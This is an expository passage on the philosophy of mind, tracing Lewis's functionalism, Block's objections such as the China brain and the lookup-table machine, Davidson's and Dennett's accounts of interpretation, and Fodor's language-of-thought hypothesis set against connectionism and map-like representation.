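The philosopher David Lewis reached functionalism through the meanings of words. In 1966 he argued that an experience is, by definition, whatever state has certain typical causes and effects, and that this state would turn out to be physical. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) he claimed to have a general method for defining the new terms a scientific theory introduces. He applied this method to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), treating common-sense psychology as if it were a scientific theory, with words like "pain" as its theoretical terms. Its claims are platitudes that everyone knows, and everyone knows that everyone else knows them.

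Block illustrates the method with a toy theory of pain and worry. The version below adds a third term, the wish for help.

1. Write the whole theory as one sentence: "Skin damage causes pain, and pain causes a cry of 'ouch', and pain causes worry, and worry causes a wrinkled brow, and pain and worry together cause a wish for help, and a wish for help causes a call to the doctor."
2. Replace the mental terms with variables: "There are states x, y and z such that skin damage causes x, and x causes a cry of 'ouch', and x causes y, and y causes a wrinkled brow, and x and y together cause z, and z causes a call to the doctor." Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who introduced the technique.
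3. Define all three terms at once. Someone is in pain if there are three such states and she is in x. She is worried if she is in y, and she wishes for help if she is in z.

If T(x, y, z) stands for everything after "such that" in the second step, the definition of pain is:

she is in pain ↔ ∃x∃y∃z [T(x, y, z) and she is in x]

Lewis avoids the circularity in the behaviourists' definitions because he defines all the mental terms together, and the only descriptive words left in his definitions are about injuries, cries, brows and telephone calls.

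Block does not think the everyday meanings of the words justify this. Someone may accept that pain is the cause of worry, and that worry is the effect of pain, without accepting that pain is merely the cause of *something*. One could also easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recording of "ouch" that satisfied a toy theory but felt nothing. Lewis can reply that the full set of platitudes is much richer than any toy theory, but his reply works only if the set excludes every such machine.

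### One web of definitions, one occupant for each role

These definitions are holistic. The definition of pain contains y and z, so changing the clause about the doctor also changes the definition of pain. Taken strictly, the definition implies that a creature with nothing in the role of worry is not in pain.

Each role nevertheless has a single occupant. In humans, x might be the firing of certain nerve fibres, y might be activity in one brain circuit, and z activity in another. If physiologists found this out, the identification of pain with a physical state would follow:

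1. Pain is the state that fills role x.
2. The firing of these fibres is the state that fills role x.
3. So pain is the firing of these fibres.

Other identity theorists thought that scientists would identify mental states with brain states to keep their theories simple. Lewis thought that this identification would follow from the physiology and the meanings of the words for mental states, whether or not it simplified their theories.

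The state that fills the role may differ between kinds of creature. In a robot, it could be a state of a circuit. Block compares "pain", as Lewis uses it, to "the winning number", which may be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Both numbers are winners only because of the part they play in their lotteries. Lewis agreed that *having pain* is the same functional property in humans and robots, although different states fill the role. His mapping from mental states to physical states is therefore one-to-one within a kind of creature and one-to-many across kinds.

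Even within one kind of creature, the definitions assume that a single state fills each role, but they cannot guarantee it. If one mechanism in the human brain dealt with burns and a different one with cuts, and each had all the usual effects, no single state would fill role x. Lewis's method also leaves open whether the states that fill these roles are states of a program that humans and robots could share.

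### When the platitudes are false

If a single clause of the toy theory is false, no three states satisfy the whole sentence, and nobody has ever been in pain. Lewis wanted to avoid this, so he required only that most of the platitudes be true. The toy theory has six clauses, so if "most" means at least five, three states qualify if they satisfy any of the six shorter theories formed by leaving out one clause. People who never cry "ouch" can then still be in pain.

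Block objects that a looser definition is worse at telling states apart. Some mental states already have few platitudes about them. Wine drinkers immediately recognise the taste of tannin, but most people could say nothing about its usual causes and effects. If no platitude distinguishes two sensations, Lewis's method makes them the same state, and accepting only "most" of the platitudes can only add to such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that common sense may be less limited, because patient questioning can bring out similarities and differences that people knew about but had never put into words.

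On this method, if nearly all the platitudes are false, then nothing fills the roles and there are no beliefs or pains.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain as other people do, but whose pain has entirely different causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on. It makes him concentrate on mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as we do but has no nerve fibres like ours. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

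Lewis thought that a madman whose pain does not play the usual role and a Martian who lacks the human brain state could both be in pain. A theory that looks only at the role of a state in each individual leaves out the madman, while one that identifies pain with a human brain state leaves out the Martian. Lewis proposed instead that somebody is in pain if he is in the state that *typically* plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that plays this role in humans, and the Martian is in the state that plays it in Martians.

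Lewis gave four considerations to weigh when choosing the population: it should preferably be us, the individual should belong to it, he should not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural group such as a species. For the Martian, the last three favour Martians and outweigh the first. For the madman, all but the third favour humans. A creature that was mad, alien and the only one of its kind would have no suitable population, so it is hard to see what could make its state pain on this account.

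Relativising the mapping means that nobody could tell from the madman's behaviour that he was in pain. An investigator would have to find out which brain state plays the role of pain in most people, and then find that state in him. This last step would rely on a single internal feature, as atomistic attribution does, but that feature would not be evidence of pain without the earlier study of whole patterns of behaviour in other people.

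The theory also makes the madman's pain depend on other people. If his condition spread to nearly everyone, his brain state would feel no different to him, but it would no longer typically play the role of pain among living humans. A defender could include past generations in the population, but anyone who thinks of pain as a feeling will find it odd that whether the madman is in pain should depend on history.

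### Too many minds or too few

Block argued that functionalists cannot specify the roles at the right level of detail. Roles that are too loose admit things without minds, a fault he called liberalism, and roles that are too strict exclude creatures with minds, which he called chauvinism.

His best-known example of liberalism uses the population of China, which he put at a billion. Radios connect the people to an artificial human body, and satellites display a letter for the current state of the system. Each person is responsible for one box in a machine table that describes a real woman. When the letter and the signal from the body both match the box, that person sends the output listed there and changes the letter. For an hour, the arrangement satisfies the same table as the woman. If having a headache consists of satisfying the table in a certain way, the arrangement can have a headache.

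Block thought it absurd that a nation of people with radios could have feelings, but admitted that such intuitions are unreliable, since it also seems unlikely that grey tissue could have them. He answered that we know from our own case that brains can have feelings, and have no comparable reason to think that such a nation can.

Putnam's clause 3 would exclude the nation, since its parts are people who can feel pain. Block considered the clause ad hoc. He imagined tiny beings who fly spaceships so that the ships behave exactly like electrons and protons. A settler eats food and breathes air made of these ships until her body consists of them. Her synapses work just as before, and it is hard to believe that she can no longer feel pain. So having intelligent creatures as parts cannot be enough to rule out a mind.

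Inputs and outputs raise the same problem. If the theory specifies outputs as movements of arms and legs, it excludes intelligent creatures shaped like snakes. If it specifies them as nerve impulses, it excludes machines. If it requires only inputs and outputs of some sort, a rich person could in principle manipulate Bolivia's finances until they satisfied the same table as that person does, and the theory would then imply that the Bolivian economy has a mind.

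Functionalists could take the roles from scientific psychology instead of from platitudes, a position Block named psychofunctionalism. It deals fairly well with belief. If a nation's people used radios to copy all the information processing that psychologists find in humans, every true psychological theory about us would be true of the nation. That is a good reason to credit it with memories and beliefs, though perhaps not with feelings. But the theory is too strict. If we met Martians, traded with them, and enjoyed one another's films and novels, psychologists might still discover that Martians store a lot of information where we calculate it, or reason from many axioms and few rules where we use few axioms and many rules. Psychofunctionalism would then imply that Martians believe nothing and enjoy nothing, which Block thought was plainly wrong.

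The case is also relevant to whether "belief" matches one kind of computational state. The everyday role of belief fits both humans and Martians, so it covers two kinds of processing. A role that specified the human processing would match only one kind, but only because it excluded the Martians.

Block thought the dilemma put the burden of proof on functionalists to describe roles that avoid both faults, just as they had challenged brain-state theorists to find one physical state common to all pains, but he did not regard it as a refutation. He allowed that psychologists might some day study minds from many worlds and find laws that cover them all, in which case the problem would disappear. The psychologists might then need a family of belief-like concepts where common sense has one.

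## Attributing minds by interpreting the whole of behaviour, 1967–1991

Functionalists tried to say which inner role makes a state a belief. Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett instead asked what an observer has to assume to attribute beliefs to another creature from its behaviour. They thought the answer also revealed something about what beliefs are.

### Interpreting an unknown speaker

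Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what her words mean, and vice versa. Suppose the speaker says "garu" while standing in a downpour. If "garu" means that it is raining, she believes that it is raining, but if it means that the sun is out, she mistakenly believes that the sun is out.

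Her remark settles only a combination of the two, much as the umbrella settled only the product of Ruth's probability of rain and her dislike of getting wet. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) draws this comparison with decision theory and concludes that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and some of her beliefs together. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The interpreter finds out which sentences the speaker holds true. He can often tell that someone is sincerely asserting something before he knows what it is.
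2. He notes the circumstances. She holds "garu" true when it is raining near her.
3. He assumes that she is usually right about such obvious things, and so takes "garu" to mean that it is raining.
4. He translates longer sentences in a way that makes her beliefs mostly consistent with one another and her actions reasonable in the light of them.
5. He goes back and corrects his earlier guesses. If she says "garu" when a neighbour's hose splashes the window, he can treat this as an understandable mistake, or he can try "there is water on the window" as a translation and see whether it does better overall.

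Philosophers call the assumption in steps 3 and 4 the principle of charity. Davidson argued that interpretation requires this assumption, and denied that it was a matter of generosity. Someone can be mistaken about shops only if she has enough true beliefs about shops for the mistake to be about them. If an interpreter's translation gives her mostly false beliefs about shops, the interpreter has probably mistranslated "shop".

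McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected to charity on the grounds that if every speaker had to be mostly right, the sceptical worry that the external world might be an illusion could not arise, and it plainly does. Davidson had already accepted something close to this consequence, since "Mental Events" calls universal mistake unthinkable. The objection will therefore persuade only those who think the sceptic's story makes sense. A more ordinary difficulty is that someone who grew up among skilful liars may have many false beliefs, and an interpreter who simply tried to make him right as often as possible would get those beliefs wrong.

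### The argument against strict laws

In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson used this account of interpretation to argue that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, connect mental types with physical types. "People who think a shop is shut don't try the door" is only a rule of thumb. Davidson thought physicists could refine their rules of thumb indefinitely by adding physical detail, but that nobody could turn a rule about beliefs into a strict law without giving up the vocabulary of belief.

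His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone has the beliefs that best make sense of everything she says and does, and making sense of her includes finding her largely rational.
2. Physics has no such standard. Nobody revises the mass of a stone to make the stone more reasonable.
3. The evidence about a person is never complete, so an interpreter must always be ready to revise an attribution in the light of what she does next.
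4. Suppose there were a strict law that anyone whose brain is in state B believes that the shop is shut. A brain scan could then settle what she believes, whatever else she went on to say and do.
5. If scientists kept to this law even when it made nonsense of her, they would no longer be talking about belief. If they dropped it whenever it did so, it would not be a strict law.

Critics dispute that different standards of evidence imply the absence of strict laws. Suppose scientists have found state B in 10,000 people, all of whom plainly believe that the shop is shut. Davidson can say that if the next person in state B confidently tried the door and looked surprised to find it locked, her behaviour should outweigh the scan. But this doesn't show that there will ever be such a person, and without one the two standards never conflict.

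Davidson admitted that an exceptionless generalisation of this kind might, by a remote chance, be true. He denied only that we could have reason to think it more than roughly true. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why. Something is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is grue, but that is no reason to expect unobserved emeralds to be grue, because they would have to be blue. Davidson suggested that mental and physical terms are similarly ill-matched. He then conceded that the comparison needed serious modification, because finding a mental and a physical event together many times often is a good reason to expect the next case to be similar. He therefore needs another reason why 10,000 cases could never support a strict law.

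Davidson's argument also has to fit with his view that two events cannot be alike in every physical respect and differ mentally. On this view, anyone who matched the woman outside the shop in every physical respect, including her surroundings and her past, would also believe that the shop was shut. This is already an exceptionless generalisation from the physical to the mental. Davidson could answer that it is useless as a law, since it may cover only one person at one moment. But then his argument counts only against short physical descriptions of belief that scientists can use repeatedly, and whether any exist looks like a question for science.

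The argument is weaker still against a mapping onto computational states. Psychologists don't need strict laws. McGinn, in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, distinguishes strict laws from generalisations that hold only with a certain probability or when other things are equal, and Davidson agreed that most of science consists of rough generalisations. His principles allow for a computational state that accompanies a belief in 99% of cases. A program's formal description may also refer to valid inference or consistency, which makes it closer to the standards of interpretation than a description of particles is.

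Davidson used the absence of strict laws stated in mental terms to argue that each particular mental event is physical. Suppose the woman notices the lowered shutters and this makes her foot press the brake. Davidson assumed that a strict law covers every cause and its effect. If no strict law is stated in terms of noticing, the law covering this case must apply to her noticing under some physical description, so the noticing is a physical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that this argument was unusual, because earlier identity theorists had thought they needed laws linking mental types with brain types before they could identify any particular mental event with a brain event, whereas Davidson's argument required that there be no such laws.

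### Lewis and the problem of Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, set a similar problem about a man called Karl, but gave the interpreter much more information: the mass and charge of every particle in Karl's body, his whole physical history, and which physical events depend on which others. The interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, and what his sentences mean. Nobody could collect so much information, so the problem is about what makes it true that Karl has certain beliefs, and only indirectly about how to find out.

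Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true. Lewis prefers to work out the speaker's beliefs and desires first. He calls the speaker Karl and uses two principles: Karl's beliefs and desires must make his actions reasonable, and they should be the ones we would have had in his place, with his experiences. The interpreter then turns to Karl's language, assuming that Karl is generally truthful.

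The requirement that actions be reasonable rules out very few explanations on its own. Suppose Karl raises his arm at a meeting. He may want a motion to pass and believe that a raised arm counts as a vote, or he may want to dry his sleeve and believe that the air is drier near the ceiling. Either explanation makes the movement reasonable. Charity favours the first, unless Karl's past would have led us to believe the second claim about the air too. Lewis's version of charity also allows us to attribute false beliefs to the man who grew up among liars, because in his place we would have been fooled as well.

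In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that his question would have been the right one only if Karl were a unique being. This correction matches his treatment of the madman's pain, which depended on the state that plays the role of pain in other people.

### Treating a system as a rational agent

Dennett proposed a simpler test, by which something is a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance toward it. This means working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we predict it from how a thing is supposed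 to work.

Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at his head. It would be hopeless to predict this by tracing light from the brick to his eyes and then signals through his nerves. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives another example, a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and its effect depends much more on what it means to passers-by than on its colour or lettering.

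Dennett used the Game of Life to argue that talk of beliefs is more than a makeshift for observers who don't know enough physics. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its neighbours are on. An observer can see every cell and knows this rule, which is the grid's only law. One pattern of five cells, called a glider, appears to crawl diagonally across the grid, and predicting where it will go is still far easier than recalculating every cell. A vast arrangement of gliders and other patterns could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who recognised what it was doing could predict its next move by looking for a good one, without following trillions of cells through many thousands of steps.

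McCarthy's thermostat raises the question of how rich a pattern of behaviour must be to justify attributing beliefs. According to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, attributing beliefs to a machine is sometimes necessary to express what is known about its state. McCarthy argued that programmers often can't see what state a program is in, even when they wrote every line of it, and that a full simulation might be a billion times too slow. Neither reason applies to a thermostat, but he defended including this simple case by comparing its exclusion to starting the number system at two. He also liked the way an electric blanket's instructions used "think" to help owners predict a mistake, warning that if they put the control on a radiator, it would "think" the whole room was hot and leave the bed too cold.

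In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's view his favourite exaggerated claim about computers and says that he admires McCarthy's courage.

Dennett's approach suggests a more useful objection than ridicule to the idea that a thermostat has beliefs. The rule "It switches the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21" already predicts everything the thermostat will do, so adding beliefs and a goal improves no prediction. The beliefs could also be about almost anything. If somebody connected the same switch to a float in a water tank, its states would fit "the tank is too empty" as well as they had fitted "the room is too cold". If the thermostat could also see people shivering, understand complaints and order its own fuel, far fewer interpretations would fit its behaviour, and the simple rule would no longer predict what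 it did. There is no obvious point at which adding such abilities produces belief, and on Dennett's view there doesn't have to be one.

### Patterns in 900 dots

If the pattern is what matters, we need to know when a pattern is real. Dennett discussed pictures made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, making five black bars. It also adds random noise, which turns some dots the wrong colour. Anyone can send an exact copy of a picture by listing the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than this dot-by-dot list.

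One could instead send "five bars, except for the following dots". Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so this works well for 9 exceptions, which take about 90 bits. It works badly for 225 exceptions, which would take 2,250. A better code marks every dot as "normal" or "exception" and uses very short codes for whichever mark is common. If a proportion q of the dots are exceptions, the smallest average number of bits for all the marks is

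900 × [q × log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1/(1 − q))]

At 1% noise, each exception takes 6.64 bits to encode and each normal dot takes 0.0145. With 9 exceptions and 891 normal dots, the total is about 60 + 13 = 73 bits. The figures for the other noise levels Dennett used are as follows.

| Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 92% |
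| 10% | 90 | 422 | 53% |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 19% |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 9% |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | None |

Stating the pattern takes a few more bits, so at 50% noise the description is slightly longer than the plain list. At 25% noise, a quarter of the dots are wrong, but the pattern still saves 170 bits, and someone who used it to bet on the colour of a hidden dot would win three times out of four. Dennett thought beliefs are real in the same way. Predictions based on people's beliefs often fail, but they do far better than chance.

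The same numbers show why a single response is weak evidence. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a picture contains bars with 25% noise or is completely random. The probability that a dot fits the bars is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so one dot that fits favours the bars by only 1.5 to 1. If 15 dots out of 20 fit, the evidence favours the bars by about 14 to 1. If 75 out of 100 fit, it favours them by about 480,000 to 1. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but mistakes about people often are not, so evidence about a mind usually builds up more slowly.

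### One pattern from two processes

Dennett made another set of pictures differently, by scattering black dots most densely around five vertical lines and more thinly on either side. He then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random over the picture and changed all the dots inside it to the colour of the majority. After many rounds, bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although nothing in the process specified ten black dots followed by ten white.

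Fodor thought that common-sense psychology works because the pattern exists in a purer form as structures in the brain. Dennett's second process shows that this doesn't follow. The neat edges of "she believes that the shop is shut" might come from putting something much messier into words. A close look can still distinguish the two kinds of picture, because the second process more often puts an edge a dot or two out of place. So evidence about a system's insides can reveal how it produces a pattern, but the pattern is real either way.

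If Dennett is right, common-sense psychology could be true of someone without mapping one-to-one onto her computational states. Mölder (2018) develops this idea in *Mind Re-ascribed* and allows that one everyday mental kind could correspond to several kinds of brain state. He quotes Dennett's comparison of mental concepts with the concept of dust. Anything that gathers on bookshelves in the right way is dust, so nobody could discover what dust really is in the way chemists discovered what water is. For anyone who thinks of a pain as a particular feeling, the comparison suits belief better than pain.

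### A machine that looks up its answers

Putnam's super-spartans had pain without the usual behaviour. It is harder to construct a case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence, because pretending perfectly to be intelligent would seem to require intelligence. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described a machine that he thought could behave intelligently without having any intelligence.

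A judge types to the machine for an hour. Typing speed and the number of keys are limited, so only finitely many conversations are possible. Before the test, programmers write down every possible opening remark and one sensible reply to each. Under each reply, they list everything the judge could type next, with a reply to each of those, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. They keep the answers consistent by imagining what Block's aunt would say. During the test, the machine looks up the judge's remark, prints the stored reply and moves to the next branch.

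In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block gives examples from a later version. Asked to explain general relativity, the aunt tells the judge to ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge types "xyxyxy", she says her nephew warned her about weird messages. The machine has a sensible answer to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He extended the argument to a robot that looks up its movements, since an intelligent creature could have senses that distinguish only finitely many inputs.

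The obvious reply is that the table is too big. Block supposed there might be 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the table stores replies only to the judge's half, the number falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰. Physicists commonly estimate that the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ particles. Even if every particle could store one reply, the table could cover only the judge's first five remarks, because five remarks need 10⁷⁵ replies and six need 10⁹⁰.

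Block answered that his target was a claim about the concept of intelligence. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity should be as impossible as a married bachelor, whatever the laws of physics. This answer works against that definition, but it has little force against someone who only treats flexible behaviour as evidence of intelligence, since a long and varied conversation in the real world can rule out a complete table of responses.

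Ordinary conversation can't easily rule out simple tricks. Block mentions a 1991 contest in Boston in which five out of ten judges took a simple program for a human. The program was a version of ELIZA, which picks out key words and turns the user's sentences into questions. One judge typed, "You're trying to make this difficult for me, aren't you?" The program swapped the pronouns and produced a garbled question that still ended in "aren't you". That unusual sentence revealed more about the program than pages of ordinary conversation could have, because the programmer had not planned for it. An interrogator therefore learns more by varying the questions than by asking many of the same sort.

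The definition could also require an intelligent system to produce its answers without a table that grows explosively. Block replied that adding this requirement concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

Another reply is that the machine's answers came from its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun first, as a response to exactly that conversation. Block compared the machine with a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his chess is theirs. Someone who attributes minds on the basis of a whole pattern of behaviour can therefore say that the machine's answers show the programmers' intelligence rather than its own. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the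 character of its linguistic behaviour reveals this, rather than the character of its internal processes.

Block noted that the table could in principle have arisen by accident, without programmers. An interpreter could then attribute the sensible answers to an enormous coincidence. But both versions of the reply depend on the table's history, which the judge can't learn from the conversation. Interpretationists must therefore either count that history as part of the pattern or accept that the machine has a mind. Dennett's test for real patterns doesn't let them avoid this choice, because the description "she answers like a sensible aunt who knows no physics" would compress the machine's replies very well.

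Block's argument excludes one way of producing sensible behaviour from counting as intelligent, but he was careful not to claim that only one way is left. His Martian example suggests that "intelligent" may still cover many kinds of computational state.

### When two interpretations fit

Davidson and Dennett both accepted Quine's view that more than one interpretation may fit all the evidence about a person. Critics take this to show that beliefs are not real, since there would be no fact about which interpretation was correct. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson replied that the air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Two interpretations may likewise express the same facts about someone's thoughts in different sentences.

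This works if one interpretation can be converted into the other, as with the two temperature scales. Dennett thought real disagreements were also possible. In his example, Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions. Suppose both are right in 860 out of 1,000 predictions and both are wrong in 60. Of the remaining 80, Brown alone is right in 40 and Jones alone in the other 40, so each is right 900 times.

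If somebody found a rule for when to trust Brown and when to trust Jones, a third interpretation using that rule could be right up to 940 times and would replace them both. Dennett claims that there may be no such rule. Even if Brown and Jones disagreed about whether Ella would take her own life, the outcome need not settle which interpretation was right. Jones could count his failure as noise, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts that she will order the steak. But Dennett didn't think that this defence works for every interpretation. An interpretation is bad if its defender has to say that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to invent a fantasy to explain why she thought so.

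A mathematical result limits how far this can go. In his Bactra Review piece on Dennett's book *Brainchildren*, Cosma Shalizi cites a proof, by himself and the physicist James Crutchfield, that there is essentially only one optimal way to find predictive patterns in a process. Shalizi declines to say what this implies for Quine or Dennett. It probably doesn't change the case of Brown and Jones, since neither has the best possible description of Ella. That description might be too complicated for anyone to use, and its states might not much resemble beliefs.

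Someone could also try to break the tie by examining Ella's brain. Dennett objected that investigators who predict her behaviour from details of her brain have abandoned the intentional stance, and that Brown and Jones had both agreed to treat those details as noise. But if her brain contained separate states that matched Brown's list of beliefs and not Jones's, it would be hard to maintain that the two lists were equally good. Dennett recognised this, and claimed that such a tie could be permanent only if Fodor was wrong about what lies behind the pattern.

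## Beliefs as stored sentences, and the challenge from neural networks, 1975–1995

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor described the brain structures that he thought underlay common-sense psychology as sentences in an inner language, which has a vocabulary and a grammar although nobody speaks it. On this view, the woman believes that the shop is shut because her brain stores an inner sentence with that meaning and uses it as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using it as a belief means that the sentence is available as a premise whenever it is relevant, and can help her decide how to get what she wants. Philosophers say that the sentence is in her "belief box", though they don't mean a literal box. If she merely wanted the shop to be shut, the same sentence would be in her "desire box".

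### One relation for each attitude

Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, states the proposal precisely. For each attitude A there is a computational relation R that belongs to A alone, such that for any person S and any proposition P:

S has attitude A towards P ↔ S stands in R to an inner sentence that means P

If A is belief, R is the relation of having a sentence in one's belief box. This was the clearest one-to-one mapping anyone had offered between an everyday mental category and a computational one. It also avoided several of Block and Fodor's objections to machine tables, because a person can store thousands of sentences at once, a grammar can generate an unlimited number of sentences, and the inner sentence for "it is cold" can be part of the one for "it is cold and wet".

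Not every everyday mental category can be matched to computational states. In "Methodological Solipsism" (1980), reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, Fodor argued that computational processes respond only to the form of symbols, not to their meaning or truth. His example was Terry Winograd's program, which took requests to arrange blocks and answered questions about them. The blocks did not exist, but the programmer had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. Everything the program "believed" about them was therefore false, yet it ran just as well. Since nobody can know something false, Fodor accepted that knowledge falls outside computational psychology, even if belief does not.

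Particular beliefs raise another difficulty. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother, but he set out to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. "I will marry Jocasta" and "I will marry my mother" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but he must have had a different inner sentence for each. If we count beliefs by what would make them true, he had two sentences for one belief.

Matching sentences in different heads is harder still. Suppose Smith and Jones both believe that snow is white. Aydede thinks it extremely unlikely that their inner sentences are physically alike. We could match the sentences by meaning, but computation has no access to meaning. If we instead match them by their causal links to other sentences, people with different opinions may hardly ever share one. Fodor, who attacked content holism, could not welcome that result. The mapping is therefore much clearer for belief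 in general than for the belief that snow is white.

### Thoughts with parts

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally argued that the only plausible psychological models of the time assumed inner representations structured like a language. That argument would fail as soon as a good rival model appeared. He later relied on two features of thought itself.

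One of Fodor's arguments for an inner language is that thought is productive, meaning there is no end to the new things people can think. He and Block had already used this point against machine tables. If thoughts had no parts, each new one would need a new kind of state. But an inner language with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs can form 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million sentences like "elephants despise bowling", and learning one more noun adds another 200,100.

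The other is its systematicity. Anyone who can think that the neighbour dislikes the shopkeeper can normally also think that the shopkeeper dislikes the neighbour. We should expect this if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. If they were unrelated states, it would be a coincidence that people who can have one can have the other. This argument works even if people can think only finitely many thoughts.

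In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted their view with connectionism, which models the mind with artificial neural networks. *Systematicity redux* presents their challenge as a dilemma: a network that cannot explain why thought is systematic is not an adequate theory of thought, and one that explains it by running a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought. According to *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004), much of the later debate was about whether networks could explain systematicity another way.

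Both arguments are good reasons to think that thoughts have parts that can recombine. Showing that these parts combine the way words do requires a further argument.

### The queen that comes out early

If the mapping is one-to-one, every correct attribution of a belief must correspond to an inner sentence. In "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), Dennett gave what looks like a counterexample. The designer of a chess program had criticised a rival's program to him by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program, at any level, meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

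Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986) pointed out that a chess program could come to move its queen early in several ways. It also argued that we should ask what a system represents while it is running, because a program whose code contains nothing about early queen moves may still form the goal of making one during a game. The table gives four of Cummins's cases and adds, for each, a change that would stop the early queen moves.

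| How the program works | What would stop the early queen moves |
|---|---|
| In certain positions, it sets itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece, which is the queen | Giving another piece a higher rating |
| It considers weaker pieces first, and turns to the queen if none of their moves is aggressive enough, which is often the case in the opening | Accepting less aggressive moves in the opening |
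| It has poor tactics for controlling the centre, so good opponents can force it to defend its knights with the queen | Playing weaker opponents |
| It carries out the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" | Deleting the instruction |

Cummins found the case in the top row boring, because there the system constructs a representation of the goal. In the bottom row, there is an explicit instruction about the queen, but he held that only the programmer, not the program, believes the queen should come out early. A rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching, and the program carries out its instruction in the same way. It can't use the instruction as a premise or revise it in light of evidence.

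If Dennett's designer would be right to make the same remark about all four programs, then the same everyday attribution applies to four different computational arrangements. An observer could tell some of them apart by watching a broad enough range of games, since only one of the four would improve merely because its opponents got worse.

*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) sets out Fodor's reply. Fodor granted that people attribute beliefs where there is no inner sentence, but he distinguished core cases from derivative ones. People called many liquids "water" before chemists discovered that H₂O is what makes them quench thirst. Pure H₂O is now the core case, and we call other liquids "water" only in a derivative sense. Similarly, in core cases of belief, an inner representation helps to cause the behaviour, and Fodor thought a belief explains what someone does only in these cases. He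 also counted as derivative any belief that people could work out but have never stored, such as that there are fewer than eleven planets.

There is good reason for some restriction like this, since planets move as Kepler's laws describe but nobody thinks they believe those laws. According to Fodor, this is because no representation of the laws helps to move them. But his reply also limits the mapping to core cases. He needs a way to identify these cases that doesn't depend on finding an inner sentence, or the mapping will be true by definition. If most everyday attributions turned out to be derivative, the mapping would hold for only a small part of common-sense psychology.

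Chandler prefers to say that the chess program has a tacit desire, because its behaviour has the function of bringing the queen out early. This criterion excludes the planets, whose motion has no function. But it does not fit the programs in the middle two rows of the table, because no designer intended their early queen moves.

### One map, many beliefs

A brain might also represent what someone believes without a separate item for each belief. In 1994 Lewis suggested that inner representations may be more like maps than sentences. Like sentences, maps are productive and systematic. If a system can represent the river as north of the mountain, it can normally represent the mountain as north of the river by rearranging the same parts.

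A map of 20 villages needs 40 numbers, two for the position of each village, and these fix the distances between all 190 pairs. If someone learns that one village is farther north than she thought, she can move it on her map, and its distances from the other 19 change at once. If she had stored the distances as sentences, she would have to infer and correct each of the 19 separately. People don't seem to make so many inferences whenever they change their minds, which is some evidence that beliefs are stored more like maps than like sentences.

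However, people sometimes fail to update related beliefs. A woman may learn that a village is farther away than she thought and still allow the same time to walk there. The sentence view can explain this as a failure to update one sentence, whereas the map view requires two maps that disagree and some way of choosing between them. A sentence can also leave open how many lakes lie east of the mountain, which a map cannot easily do. Perhaps people use both kinds of representation.

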